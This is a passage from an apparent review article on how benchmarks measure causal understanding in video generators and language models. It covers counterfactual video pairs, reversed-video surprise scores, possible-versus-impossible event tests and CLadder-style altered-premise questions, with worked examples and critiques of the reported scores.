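Li, Xu and colleagues audited 90 chain reactions. In 76 of them (the 84.4% mentioned earlier), the first error was in scene consistency or in whether an event occurred. In the other 14, it was in the causal path, the order of events or the ending. They call the first group foundational failures and infer that models mostly fail to establish a stable world in which causes could operate.

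This may not be only a rendering problem, unrelated to causal knowledge. The audit's method favours early failures, because an object can change shape from the opening frames, well before the ending can go wrong. The category of event occurrence also includes events that happen in the wrong direction, with the wrong target or through the wrong kind of interaction, and a model that had learned the wrong mechanism would make these same mistakes. The 90 videos come from only four scenes.

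Another experiment in the same work separates the two explanations better. It used prompts at three levels of detail. Level 1 describes only the starting state, Level 2 adds the triggering event, and Level 3 describes the full sequence of events, including the ending. An automated evaluator answered questions such as whether each event occurred and whether one event directly led to another. It agreed with a human reviewer on 89 of 100 questions.

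Cosmos3-Nano, the best model on these questions at Level 1, produced 47.3% of the triggering and intermediate events at that level and 79.3% at Level 3. About a third of the events therefore appeared only when the prompt spelled them out, and about a fifth were missing even then. This suggests that the model has both kinds of failure. The comparison is imperfect because the Level 1 prompts are technical lists, while the Level 3 prompts are ordinary prose, which is probably closer to the captions that video models learn from.

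HunyuanVideo-I2V did not benefit, scoring 17.4% over all questions at Level 1 and 16.7% at Level 3. The average across the nine models rose from 19.3% to 32.5%. The overlap between generated and simulated motion at matching moments rose much less in absolute terms, from 0.043 to 0.067. Allowing the generated clip to run early, late or at a varying speed raised the Level 3 overlap to only 0.104, so poor timing explains only part of the mismatch.

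Missing events could account for most of the low scores on the questions about direct causal links, which look like the best evidence on causal knowledge. An answer to these questions also counts as wrong when either of the two events is missing. Cosmos3-Nano got 22.3% of them right at Level 1. If events occurred independently, both events in a linked pair would be present in 0.473², or 22.4%, of cases. Wan2.2-I2V-A14B scored 14.0%, and the same calculation gives 13.8%. These estimates are rough, since events in a chain tend to occur or fail together, but the models may have connected events correctly in many of the cases where both were present. Accuracy on links whose two events both occurred would settle this, and Li, Xu and colleagues define such a measure alongside their main scores.

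### Changing the camera, the colour or the object

The changes in *What-If World* and CausalCascade should usually alter what happens, but half of the changes in *CRONOS* should not. Begiristain and colleagues use the video-game software Unreal Engine to render three events: an object falls off an edge, one object hits another, or an object rolls behind an obstacle and reappears. They vary the camera position, the object's appearance, the type of object and the scene. Changing the camera position or the object's appearance leaves the physics unchanged, so these are expected-no-change pairs. A different object can have a different mass or friction, and a different scene can have a higher edge, so the correct motion may differ in those pairs.

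The benchmark simulates every combination of five scenes, five objects, three appearances and four viewpoints with three sets of physical parameters, which gives 900 videos of falls and 900 of collisions. It has only 225 videos of occlusions because the camera has to stay in one position.

Programs and an automated judge score each generated clip on background stability, similarity of the motion to a simulated reference, stability of the objects' appearance, stability of their 3D shape, and physical plausibility. A clip succeeds only if it passes a threshold on all five and no object vanishes.

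Sensitivity to a change is calculated from the same scores, using the ratio described earlier. The average difference between edited versions is divided by the average difference between seeds, and the result is averaged over all the measures. Suppose a model's motion scores for a red, a blue and a green ball, generated from the same seed, are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. The three differences are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, which average 0.2. If two seeds typically differ by 0.1, the ratio is 2, so recolouring the ball changes the motion score twice as much as changing the seed does.

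The divisor is an average over all the models, which makes the models easier to compare but makes it harder to tell whether a given model reacts to colour itself. A model whose clips vary unusually widely from seed to seed can get a ratio above 1 even if it responds no more strongly to the colour change than to a new seed.

More importantly, as Begiristain and colleagues state, sensitivity measures whether the quality of the clips is stable. It doesn't measure whether the same thing happens in them. A model that made every ball hover in mid-air would be equally bad from all four viewpoints, so its sensitivity would be near zero. Clips can also get similar scores while showing different outcomes. For collisions, the three reference simulations give the moving object a low, a medium and a high mass, and a clip gets the motion score of its best match. A model could generate the light-object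 outcome from one viewpoint and the heavy-object outcome from another and receive a high score for both, even though moving a camera can't change an object's mass.

Changes of appearance affected quality least. Changing the scene or the type of object had larger effects, and so did changing the viewpoint, for every model. Begiristain and colleagues infer that the models encode events in a way that depends on the view. Because the camera's position doesn't influence the collision itself, the effect of viewpoint is evidence against a three-dimensional representation of the scene that works equally well from all sides. A simpler possibility is that some viewpoints are rarer in the training data and harder to generate.

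Several models also received the first five frames instead of one, which show the direction and speed of the motion. This raised the success rate of Cosmos3-Super from 19% to 30%. Sensitivity, averaged over the types of change, fell in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and event and stayed the same in the other two. Some of the instability with a single frame therefore comes from missing information about the motion. A larger version of one model did no better than a smaller one.

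*CRONOS* includes open models from 2026 that are newer than most of those in the other two benchmarks. MiniMax-H3 had the highest success rate, 36%, followed by Cosmos3-Super with 30%. The others were between 1% and 23%. Most of MiniMax-H3's failures must come from requirements other than physical plausibility, on which it scored 0.91. For this score, the judge answers ten questions about each clip, such as whether the object hits the ground after it falls, and the clip gets 1 / (1 + number of wrong answers). One wrong answer halves a clip's score, so an average of 0.91 means that at most 18% of the clips had any wrong answer, while 64% failed overall. MiniMax-H3 often failed on background stability. Cosmos3-Super, which scored up to 0.92 on plausibility, often failed because objects changed their appearance.

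HunyuanVideo-1.5 scored only 0.48 for plausibility, although its backgrounds were comparatively steady. The newest open models in this comparison have made considerable progress at showing the expected event, at least in short clips of one or two objects. But the prompts describe the event in general terms, including that the object falls or collides, so the models may have improved at depicting a described event without improving at predicting one. *CRONOS* also doesn't test whether the models respond correctly to a heavier object, because the three masses serve only as alternative references for the same input.

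### Instructions and consequences

When the change is specified in a text prompt, a model may also fail because it doesn't follow the prompt. It may have learned how cars behave on ice but still generate a clip in which the car never brakes hard. The intervention do(brake hard) did not take place, so the clip can't show what the model would have predicted if it had.

In 2,007 of the 2,871 pairs in *What-If World*, at least one video failed the adherence check, most often because the model left out the prompted action. Cai and colleagues trace about half of the wrong outcomes to an earlier error, such as a gripper that never made contact. Grok Imagine got the outcome right in 78% of pairs that contrasted gentle with hard braking, but in none of the pairs where a car either kept its speed or braked behind another vehicle. It carried out only 28% of the instructions in those pairs. Since it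 can generate a braking car, the zero isn't evidence that it can't model the effect of braking.

If poor instruction following were the whole explanation, outcomes should be right once the prompted difference is visible in the pair. The pass rates that Cai and colleagues report for individual categories make it possible to check this. The table adds up all nine models:

| What differs between the prompts | Pairs | Prompted difference visible | Outcome right |
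|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle or hard acceleration | 126 | 92 | 95 |
| Gentle or hard braking | 162 | 44 | 51 |
| Gripper closes before or after reaching the object | 198 | 62 | 43 |
| Normal or slippery road | 134 | 85 | 20 |
| Light or heavy object | 135 | 38 | 10 |

For acceleration and braking, the videos showed the right outcome about as often as the right action. Models that followed the prompt mostly got the consequence right too, and braking scored low because of videos in which the two actions did not differ as they should. The two indistinguishable stopping distances in the opening example are therefore weak evidence about a model's knowledge of braking, unless the cars visibly brake differently.

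For friction, by contrast, at least 65 of the 85 pairs with the right visible difference had the wrong outcome. Kling 3.0 is the clearest case. It showed the difference in 14 of 15 pairs and kept the background the same in all 15, but got the outcome right in only three. Here the model incorporated the condition but failed to apply it to the outcome. The altered opening frames probably helped with the visible difference, but that doesn't weaken the point, since a model with ice in its opening frame has received that condition in two ways. Kling may instead have had trouble rendering a long skid, since half of its individual videos in this category failed the physics check.

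The result for mass is harder to interpret. The prompted difference was visible in only 38 of 135 pairs, so the 7.4% score mainly reflects failures at the first stage. Mass is also invisible, so it is unclear what the judge should look for before the object moves.

Cai and colleagues tried to isolate the step from action to consequence by adding the outcome to the prompts for Grok Imagine, for example that the gap to the car in front increases. The outcome score rose from 45.1% to 52.0%, although the two runs did not cover exactly the same categories. If the model's only difficulty had been inferring the consequence, stating it should have raised the score much more. They conclude that a large part of the problem is rendering. But a model that fails to follow the action described in a prompt may also fail to follow the stated outcome. In *PhysResponse*, described above, prompts that stated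 the outcome came with a much larger difference in the best score, so the result for Grok Imagine may not hold for other models.

Changes in the picture avoid the problem because there is no instruction to ignore. The displaced domino in CausalCascade is a good example for this reason, so it is unfortunate that the Effect measure can't distinguish a wrong response from a misplaced one. Researchers who train small video models from scratch can control the training data as well as how the model receives the change.

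This distinction doesn't matter to someone who wants to use a video model to compare two possible actions. If the clips for braking gently and braking hard are the same, the comparison is useless whatever the reason. The reason does matter for judging what the model has learned about causes. Failures on the friction pairs are stronger evidence than failures on the braking and mass pairs, because in the friction pairs the models usually showed the changed condition but not its effect.

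## Reversed and impossible videos: measuring a model's surprise

Six-month-old infants can't follow instructions, so psychologists infer what they perceive from how long they look. *The perception of causality in infancy* (Saxe and Carey, 2006) describes how Leslie and Keeble used this approach in 1987 to study whether infants perceive causes. One group of infants repeatedly watched a film in which object A ran into object B and B immediately moved off. Adults who see this say that A launched B. A second group watched the same film with a delay before B moved, which removes that impression in adults. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers played the films backwards and measured whether the infants started looking again.

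Reversing either film changes the order and direction of the movements, so renewed interest alone might only mean that the infants noticed the new direction. Reversing the launching film also swaps the causal roles, because B now launches A. Infants who had watched the launching film regained interest when they saw it reversed, but those who had watched the delayed film did not. The lecture notes *Detecting Launching* caution that this result shows infants can tell the events apart but is not yet strong evidence that they perceive causes.

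The reversed launch was new to the infants, but it was physically possible. Another method, violation of expectation, tests whether infants look longer at an event that should be impossible. In a study by Kotovsky and Baillargeon that Saxe and Carey also review, an object rolled down a ramp towards a second object, and a screen hid the place where they would meet. When the second object moved, infants of seven and a half months looked longer if they had seen a barrier blocking the way than if the barrier had a gap. When the second object stayed still, they looked longer if the barrier had a gap. Whether an outcome surprised the infants therefore depended on whether the barrier blocked the way.

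### Denoising loss as surprise

Researchers have adapted these methods to video generators, most of which are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to a video and the network estimates what was added. The error in this estimate is the denoising loss. Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, use it to compare two finished videos:

1. Add the same random noise, at the same strength, to both videos.
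2. Let the network estimate the noise in each.
3. Calculate the squared difference between the estimated and the actual noise.
4. Repeat this at ten noise strengths and average the results for each video.
5. Count the video with the higher average loss as the more surprising one.

Using identical noise for both videos ensures that neither gets an easier noise sample. The model doesn't generate anything, so the result doesn't depend on whether it can follow an instruction or render a collision.

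The justification is a mathematical bound. Let p(x) be the probability density that the model assigns to video x, and L(x) its denoising loss. With a suitable weighting of the noise strengths,

−log p(x) ≤ L(x) + C,

where C is the same for every video. A low loss therefore guarantees that the model does not consider the video too improbable. It doesn't guarantee that the video with the lower loss is the more probable of two. Suppose C is 0 and the losses are 10 and 11. The true values of −log p could be 9.5 and 9, in which case the second video is more probable despite its higher loss. Yuan and colleagues treat a lower loss as equivalent to a higher likelihood, which is a reasonable working assumption but does not follow from the bound. An equal-weighted average over ten noise strengths is also only an approximation to the quantity in the bound.

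Even exact probabilities would not show which causal model is right, because each clip can have the same probability under different causal models, as in the earlier film crew example.

### Playing real videos backwards

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *YoCausal*, apply the method to 1,232 real videos and their reversed versions. The videos come from four collections: 500 clips of everyday events, 132 of physics experiments, 400 of human actions and 200 of animals. The benchmark has two scores. The Reverse Surprise Index (RSI) is the share of videos for which the reversed version has the higher loss:

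RSI = share of videos with L(reversed) > L(forward)

Random guessing would give 50%. The overall RSI is the average of the four collections, with equal weight for each.

The second score plays the role of Leslie and Keeble's delayed film. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about videos, sorts the clips into those that visibly show one event causing another, such as a hammer shattering a vase, and those that don't, such as a car cruising along a highway. The Causality Cognition Index (CCI) is the difference between the two groups:

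CCI = RSI(causal videos) − RSI(non-causal videos)

Suppose a collection has 100 causal and 100 non-causal videos. If a model has a higher loss for the reversed version of 60 videos of each kind, its RSI is 60% and its CCI is 0. If another model has a higher loss for the reversed version of 55 causal and 45 non-causal videos, its RSI is only 50%, but its CCI is +10 percentage points. The size of the difference in loss doesn't affect either score, so a vase video with a loss of 0.210 forwards and 0.214 backwards counts as a full success.

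The table shows scores for people and 13 open models, all from 2023 to 2025. The first five columns are percentages, and the CCI is in percentage points.

| | Everyday | Physics | Human actions | Animals | RSI | CCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.6 | 91.7 | 76.0 | 72.0 | 79.1 | +8.7 |
| LTX-Video-2B | 58.6 | 57.6 | 54.3 | 65.0 | 58.9 | −0.2 |
| LTX-Video-13B | 61.2 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 69.5 | 56.5 | −4.3 |
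| Wan2.2-A14B | 36.8 | 77.3 | 66.2 | 36.5 | 54.2 | +5.5 |
| Wan2.1-14B | 37.6 | 70.5 | 66.9 | 38.0 | 53.2 | +5.9 |
| HunyuanVideo | 25.8 | 64.4 | 86.5 | 31.5 | 52.0 | −0.3 |
| Wan2.2-5B | 34.4 | 72.0 | 63.8 | 37.5 | 51.9 | −2.1 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 31.1 | 67.4 | 63.2 | 38.0 | 49.9 | +5.1 |
| Mochi 1 | 37.8 | 43.2 | 76.5 | 39.0 | 49.1 | +3.9 |
| CogVideoX1.5-5B | 28.8 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 33.5 | 46.8 | +4.9 |
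| AnimateDiff (SD 1.5) | 33.0 | 32.6 | 61.7 | 55.5 | 45.7 | −5.2 |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | 29.8 | 59.1 | 59.2 | 34.0 | 45.5 | +5.4 |
| CogVideoX-2B | 33.2 | 40.2 | 56.6 | 36.0 | 41.5 | +0.9 |
| AnimateDiff (SDXL) | 27.8 | 41.7 | 48.7 | 46.5 | 41.2 | −5.1 |

The human scores understate how well people did when they gave a definite answer. People answered "unknown" for about 20% of the videos, and each of these counted as half a success, so they must have been right about 86% of the time on the rest.

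HunyuanVideo's near-chance average of 52% combines 86.5% on human actions, which is better than people, with 25.8% on everyday events. Guessing on 500 videos would rarely give a score more than about four points from 50%. Reversing HunyuanVideo's choices on the everyday clips would make it right 74.2% of the time, almost as often as people. Its loss clearly depends on the direction of time, but is often lower for the reversed video. Eleven of the 13 models have a lower loss on the reversed version of most everyday clips.

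Xie and colleagues suggest that such models have learned local visual smoothness without learning the arrow of time. That would explain scores near 50%, but not scores near 25%, where something must make the clips easier to denoise backwards. One possible cause is the encoder that compresses each clip before noise is added, since it may handle the two directions differently for reasons unrelated to the event.

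### High on one index, low on the other

The two LTX models have the highest RSI but a CCI below zero. Xie and colleagues conclude that perceiving the arrow of time is different from understanding causality. People walk forwards whether or not they are causing anything, so a model that has learned how people usually walk will have a higher loss on reversed clips of both kinds. The higher loss raises the model's RSI but cancels out in its CCI. The scores for the separate collections fit this explanation. Both LTX models do best on animals, and the larger one is slightly below 50% on the physics experiments, where causes are easiest to see.

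However, a high CCI doesn't necessarily indicate causal knowledge. Wan2.1-1.3B has the third-highest CCI, at +5.4, but its loss is higher on the reversed version for only 46.9% of causal videos and 41.6% of non-causal ones, so it gets the direction wrong more often than not in both groups. Xie and colleagues therefore say that a high CCI is unreliable when the RSI is low, and they rank the models on both scores together. This combined ranking tends to favour larger models.

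The differences are also small given the number of videos. If half of each collection is causal, the standard error of a CCI is about three points. The best score, +5.9, is then about two standard errors above zero, and the worst, −5.2, is nearly as far below it. Xie and colleagues report that several models are above zero with 90% confidence, but with 13 models, about one could pass by chance.

### What the controls rule out

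A model could detect reversal from how the amount of motion changes over a clip, for example if most clips start with a burst of movement. Xie and colleagues therefore repeated the RSI test on the 30% of videos in which this pattern is most similar forwards and backwards. The scores barely changed, so this cue does not explain them. The test doesn't control for the direction of motion or irreversible changes such as splashing, because a clip can have a steady amount of motion and still contain both.

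Captions are another possible cue. The model receives the original caption with both versions, so a reversed clip of someone opening a door no longer matches its description. Without captions, the RSI of three models fell by 0.9 to 2.4 points. Most of the signal therefore doesn't come from the text, although HunyuanVideo's small margin above 50% shrank from 2.0 to 1.2 points. HunyuanVideo's CCI fell from −0.3 to −3.0, while CogVideoX-5B's rose from 5.1 to 6.2. For LTX-Video-2B, this comparison lists a CCI of +0.93 with captions, but the full results give −0.20. The +0.93 is probably a copying error, because it matches CogVideoX-2B's score in the full results.

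The causal labels agree fairly well with human labels, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed and false detections) of 83% on 60 videos. When Xie and colleagues sorted the videos with two other vision-language models, the rank correlation between the resulting rankings was 0.67 to 0.69, which means that about one in six pairs of video models switched order. The agreement on CCI alone could be lower, because half of each ranking comes from the RSI, which doesn't depend on the labels.

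None of these checks addresses the most serious alternative explanation, that causal videos contain stronger time cues. A model can have a high loss on a reversed clip of a shattering vase because the fragments fly together, without representing the hammer as the cause. Leslie and Keeble compared nearly identical films, whereas *YoCausal* compares videos of different scenes, such as hammers and highways. A closer copy of Leslie and Keeble's experiment would use the same clip twice, once with a pause between the blow and the breaking.

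Reversal also fails as a test when an event looks much the same in both directions, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge for Newton's cradle. When an elastic ball hits a resting ball of equal mass, the reversed film also shows a physically correct collision. The RSI is an asymmetry probe rather than a counterfactual one, because reversal doesn't isolate a single cause. Xie and colleagues state that they study visible cause and effect, not interventions or structural causal models.

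### Pairing possible with impossible events

*LikePhys* makes the impossible version in a simulator. Its 12 scenarios include colliding balls, a pendulum, waving cloth, a running tap and moving shadows. In each of ten variations per scenario, the videos share the same camera, lighting and objects, but some contain a single violation, such as a ball that bounces back with too much energy. The score, called the Plausibility Preference Error, is the share of pairs in which the possible video's loss is at least as high as the impossible one's:

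PPE = share of pairs with L(possible) ≥ L(impossible)

A lower error is better, and guessing gives 50%. Of 12 models, HunyuanVideo did best with 43.6%, followed by Wan2.1-14B and CogVideoX1.5-5B with 43.8% each. The worst, AnimateDiff, had 60.8%. These are averages, and errors again varied widely between scenarios. Wan2.1-14B had an error of 13.3% on pendulums and 62.9% on draped cloth. Mochi had an error of 84.4% when an object hits a pyramid, so it usually denoised the impossible version more accurately.

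Yuan and colleagues suggest that an impossible event can be visually simpler than a possible one. The same problem could affect any measure based on prediction error. For example, an object that stays still when it should move is easier to predict than one that moves.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this problem by building each scene from four videos. In one, a ball rolls down a path and a brick obstacle deflects it. In another, there is no obstacle and the ball rolls straight on. The two impossible videos swap these outcomes, so the ball passes through the brick or changes course for no reason. If a model always finds the straight path easier to predict, it will be right in one pair and wrong in the other. The barrier experiment with infants and the expected-change pairs described earlier use the same logic.

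The benchmark has 1,416 videos, which test whether objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their form, move continuously and remain solid. For models that predict video, surprise is the error between the predicted and actual continuation. Some of the models, including the V-JEPA family, predict an internal representation of the coming frames instead of generating pixels. The table shows the share of correct answers on the main set and on the original IntPhys, which has simpler scenes:

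| | IntPhys 2 | Original IntPhys |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5% | 87.2% |
| V-JEPA | 53.8% | 98.3% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 53.8% | 59.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | 49.4% | 85.4% |
| People | 96.4% | not reported |

The models had two advantages over people. Bordes and colleagues report each model's best result over many settings, and the models compared pairs of videos while people judged single ones. The low scores still don't prove that the models lack the physical principles. In *IntPhys 2*, objects stay hidden for longer and the camera often moves, so a model may fail because it has lost track of the object. But the near-perfect score on the original test doesn't carry over to more realistic scenes.

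Later results suggest that a model may answer correctly without detecting the violation. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) plots the surprise of several V-JEPA models frame by frame. In two example pairs, one that every model got right and one that every model got wrong, the curves for the possible and impossible videos were nearly the same. Small fluctuations could therefore decide which video has the higher average surprise.

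*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) compared the average error over the whole picture with the error at the place and time of the violation. In a test of a partly trained V-JEPA model on 150 pairs, the whole-picture average was right for 66 pairs, but the local measure was wrong for 19 of those. In another 24 pairs, only the local measure was right. The model performed no better than guessing on either measure, so the exact proportions may not apply to stronger models. By the end of its training, the two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs. Stronger evidence that the whole-picture average can mislead comes from a V-JEPA model trained on recordings from children's head-mounted cameras. Its accuracy on tests of continuous motion fell from about 80% to 54% when only the relevant region counted.

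### Surprise compared with generated output

A test of surprise can present events that a model would never generate, and it can reveal information that the model's output doesn't show. *Proprio* (2026) paired real videos with physically implausible ones that a model had generated. The same model's denoising error favoured the real video in 82.2% of pairs. This may partly reflect image quality, since real and generated videos differ in more than their physics. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by using matched benchmark videos. A linear readout of a diffusion model's hidden states distinguished possible from impossible events with about 81% accuracy. A generator that produces impossible videos may therefore still contain information about what is possible.

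Conversely, a low loss for the correct video doesn't mean that the model would generate it. The test compares only two videos, and the model may generate something different from both. Yuan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.44 between their scores and human ratings of the physics in the same models' generated videos, so the two kinds of evidence are related but not interchangeable. *PhysTrace* (2026) combines them by mixing the encoded possible and impossible versions of a clip, having the model remove noise from the part where they differ, and tracking which version the result approaches.

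Anyone who can use a video model can test its output, but measuring its loss requires access to the network. For closed models such as Veo 3.1 and Grok Imagine, which scored highest on the paired tests in *What-If World*, only the developers can measure it.

Measures of surprise could also test whether a model responds to mass, which the generated videos in *What-If World* rarely did. In another study that Saxe and Carey review, infants of six and a half months saw a medium-sized cylinder roll into a toy and knock it halfway across a stage. They then looked longer when a small cylinder knocked the toy all the way across than when a large one did. A version for video models could use four clips, in which a light or a heavy striker sends the target off slowly or fast. A model that tracks mass should have a higher loss when the light striker sends the target off fast or the heavy one sends it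 off slowly, provided that the striker's launch speed is the same in every clip and the clip or caption makes its mass clear.

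## Questions with altered premises

Written questions avoid the problem of rendering. A tester can state a causal rule in a sentence, even one that is false in the real world, and ask what follows from it. If the rule contradicts what a model learned in training, the correct answer differs from the familiar one, so the model's answer shows whether it used the rule.

### How CLadder generates questions

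The best-known test of this kind is CLadder (Jin et al., 2023), which has 10,112 yes/no questions covering all three of Pearl's levels. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes each item as a causal graph of yes/no variables, a query, a program that computes the answer, and a template that turns the graph and query into English. The question states the graph and the relevant probabilities, so a model needs no outside facts.

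*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2025) describes three versions of the questions. The commonsense version uses realistic variables. The anti-commonsense version replaces one of them with an unrelated variable, so that the full moon might affect the vaccination rate. The nonsense version uses an invented word for every variable, as in "zory affects gwet". CLadder also has an "easy" and a "hard" set. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hard set reverses the direction of the effects in the easy one.

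### A world in which smoking prevents lung cancer

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, give the example of a question that stipulates that smoking prevents lung cancer. With made-up numbers, a full item might go like this. A gene affects both smoking and lung cancer, and smoking affects lung cancer. Half the population carries the gene. Of the carriers, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else. The rates of lung cancer are:

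| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 50% | 70% |
| Everyone else | 10% | 20% |

Does smoking lower the chance of lung cancer? The adjustment formula from the first section gives the answer:

- P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30
- P(cancer | do(not smoke)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45

The stated facts therefore imply "yes", while a model that answers from memory will say "no". But there is another way to arrive at "no", which is to compare smokers with non-smokers directly:

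- P(cancer | smoke) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42
- P(cancer | not smoke) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30

Smokers have more cancer in this world only because most of them carry the gene. A wrong answer could come from memory or from a failure to adjust for the gene, and this item alone can't show which.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. GPT-5.5's overall score is for newly generated questions, and its commonsense score is for the easy set.

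| | Overall | Commonsense | Nonsense | Anti-commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 62.0 | 62.3 | 63.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4 with CausalCoT (2023) | 70.4 | 69.3 | 71.6 | 70.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version (2025) | 78.0 | 77.6 | 77.2 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 84.2 | 85.0 | 83.1 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning (2026) | 94.7 | 94.2 | 94.1 | 95.2 |

CausalCoT is a prompt by Jin and colleagues that leads the model through extracting the graph, identifying the type of question and calculating the answer. With it, GPT-4 got 83% of association questions right but only 62% of counterfactual ones. GPT-5.5 now does about as well as three trained graduate students, who got 94.8% on a sample of 100 questions, but it gets only 81.4% when it doesn't reason before answering. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 93.5%.

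No model in the table does much worse on the anti-commonsense version. This is a mild test, though, because few people have written about the moon's effect on vaccination, so the questions contradict little that a model could have memorized. The easy and hard sets are more demanding because their effects point in opposite directions, so a model that answered from memory of the story could not be right on both. GPT-5.5 scored 94.2% on the easy set and 94.5% on the hard one, so its answers must depend on the stated figures.

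### Shortcuts in the questions

A model can use the figures in a question without reasoning about causes. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, on surface features such as the first two probabilities in the question and whether the word "not" appears. It got 87% of CLadder questions right. Many of the questions give two probabilities and ask whether an intervention would raise the chance of an outcome, and comparing them is usually enough to get the answer.

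Clarke and colleagues also removed parts of the questions. Without the causal graph and the background conditions, the accuracy of five recent models fell by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Without some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely seen CLadder data in training and learned its patterns. Newly generated questions don't prevent models from using these patterns, because the same program writes them.

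These experiments show that many CLadder questions can be answered without causal reasoning, but they are weaker evidence about how models answer the complete questions. Comparing two probabilities is the correct causal inference when no third variable confounds the comparison. And a model that must answer yes or no to a question without numbers can still use background knowledge about the subject, which will often give the right answer for a commonsense story.

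Two types of question help to separate the explanations:

| | Random forest | GPT-5.5 with reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collider bias | 100% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 94.0% | 93.4% |

Collider questions concern two causes of a shared effect. For instance, talent and hard work both help students get into elite institutions, so the two are negatively correlated among those admitted, although neither affects the other. The answer the generator assigns depends only on whether the question asks if one cause affects the other or if it does not. A model that had learned this pattern would score 100%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores far below that. Deterministic counterfactual questions ask what stated rules imply when one fact changes. Surface features don't help predict the answers to these questions, yet both reasoning models score over 93%.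 The shortcuts that the random forest uses do not explain these scores, though some subtler pattern might.

Models can still be sensitive to irrelevant wording. Deleting "hard" from "hard-working" in one question reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% over 100 attempts to about 0%, although the deletion should not have changed the answer. GPT-5.2 scores 74.9% on this type of question when it answers directly and 99.1% when it reasons first, so the problem may arise mainly when it answers directly.

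### CounterBench and the one-word answer

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,200 counterfactual questions about chains of five to nine events with invented names. In one chain, Nuv causes Druk, the absence of Druk causes Plog, Plog causes Skrim, either Skrim or Druk causes Zimb, Zimb causes Yurd, and Yurd causes Wrox. The question is whether Wrox would occur without Nuv. It would, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs, followed by Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and Wrox. A response that followed the CausalCoT steps failed to account for the "absence of" and concluded that nothing in the chain would happen.

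Most of the models Chen and colleagues tested scored about 50%, and some gave the same answer to nearly every question. GPT-4o's score rose from 52.8% with a standard prompt to 75.8% with CausalCoT and 89.4% with a prompt that demonstrated how to work through the chain and check the result. Two doctoral students averaged 97.75% on 200 questions.

When Clarke and colleagues asked newer models for one-word answers to CounterBench questions, GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 52.1%, even with reasoning switched on. They take this as evidence that success on CLadder does not generalise. The models may be reading the questions differently. In ordinary English, "X causes Y" leaves open whether Y could also happen without X, but CounterBench assumes that it couldn't. It seems unlikely that the models can't follow the causal chain, since they get over 93% on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals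 and the older GPT-4o reached 89.4% on CounterBench. CounterBench also has surface cues, since the random forest got 79.1% on it.

### Familiar tasks under new rules

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) altered the rules of 11 familiar tasks. Models had to add two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, run programs in an invented version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. A model should succeed under both sets of rules if it uses a general method rather than one memorised for the usual rules.

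In base 9, 46 + 37 is 84. The last digits add up to thirteen, which is one nine and four, so we write 4 and carry 1. The first digits then make 8. In base 10, the answer is 83. A sum like 23 + 14 can't show whether a model switched to base 9, because the answer is 37 in both bases.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 all did worse under the altered rules, though usually better than chance. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in 9 and 11, which are closer to 10. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but did not close it. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models both reason and recite, and they caution that some altered tasks may be inherently harder.

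The simplest of these gaps has since closed for stronger models. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every number-base puzzle. A sample response in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) adds 66 and 50 in base 7 digit by digit to get 146, then converts both numbers to base 10 to check. Smaller models still struggle with longer calculations. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), the 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 left 6% of three-digit multiplications in base 7 unsolved, but 74% of four-digit ones. Longer multiplications are harder in any base, so this increase doesn't by itself show that the model relies on base 10.

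### Why a model gets the answer wrong

A model may ignore the altered premise, draw the wrong inference from it, or understand it but still answer from prior belief. Wu and colleagues tested for the first failure with a comprehension check, a much easier question that also depends on the altered premise. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so ignoring the premise doesn't explain most of its errors.

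A tester can separate all three with the smoking example by adding a check question and two variants. The check question is whether smokers or non-smokers among the carriers have more cancer. One variant keeps the numbers but replaces the words with invented ones. The other keeps the smoking story but removes the gene's influence on smoking, so that a direct comparison gives the right answer. The correct answer to the main question is "yes" in the original and both variants.

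| What the model does | Check | Smoking, with the gene | Invented words | Smoking, no confounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the stated facts | Fails | No | Guesses | No |
| Compares the groups without adjusting | Passes | No | No | Yes |
| Understands, then answers from memory | Passes | No | Yes | No |
| Reasons correctly | Passes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

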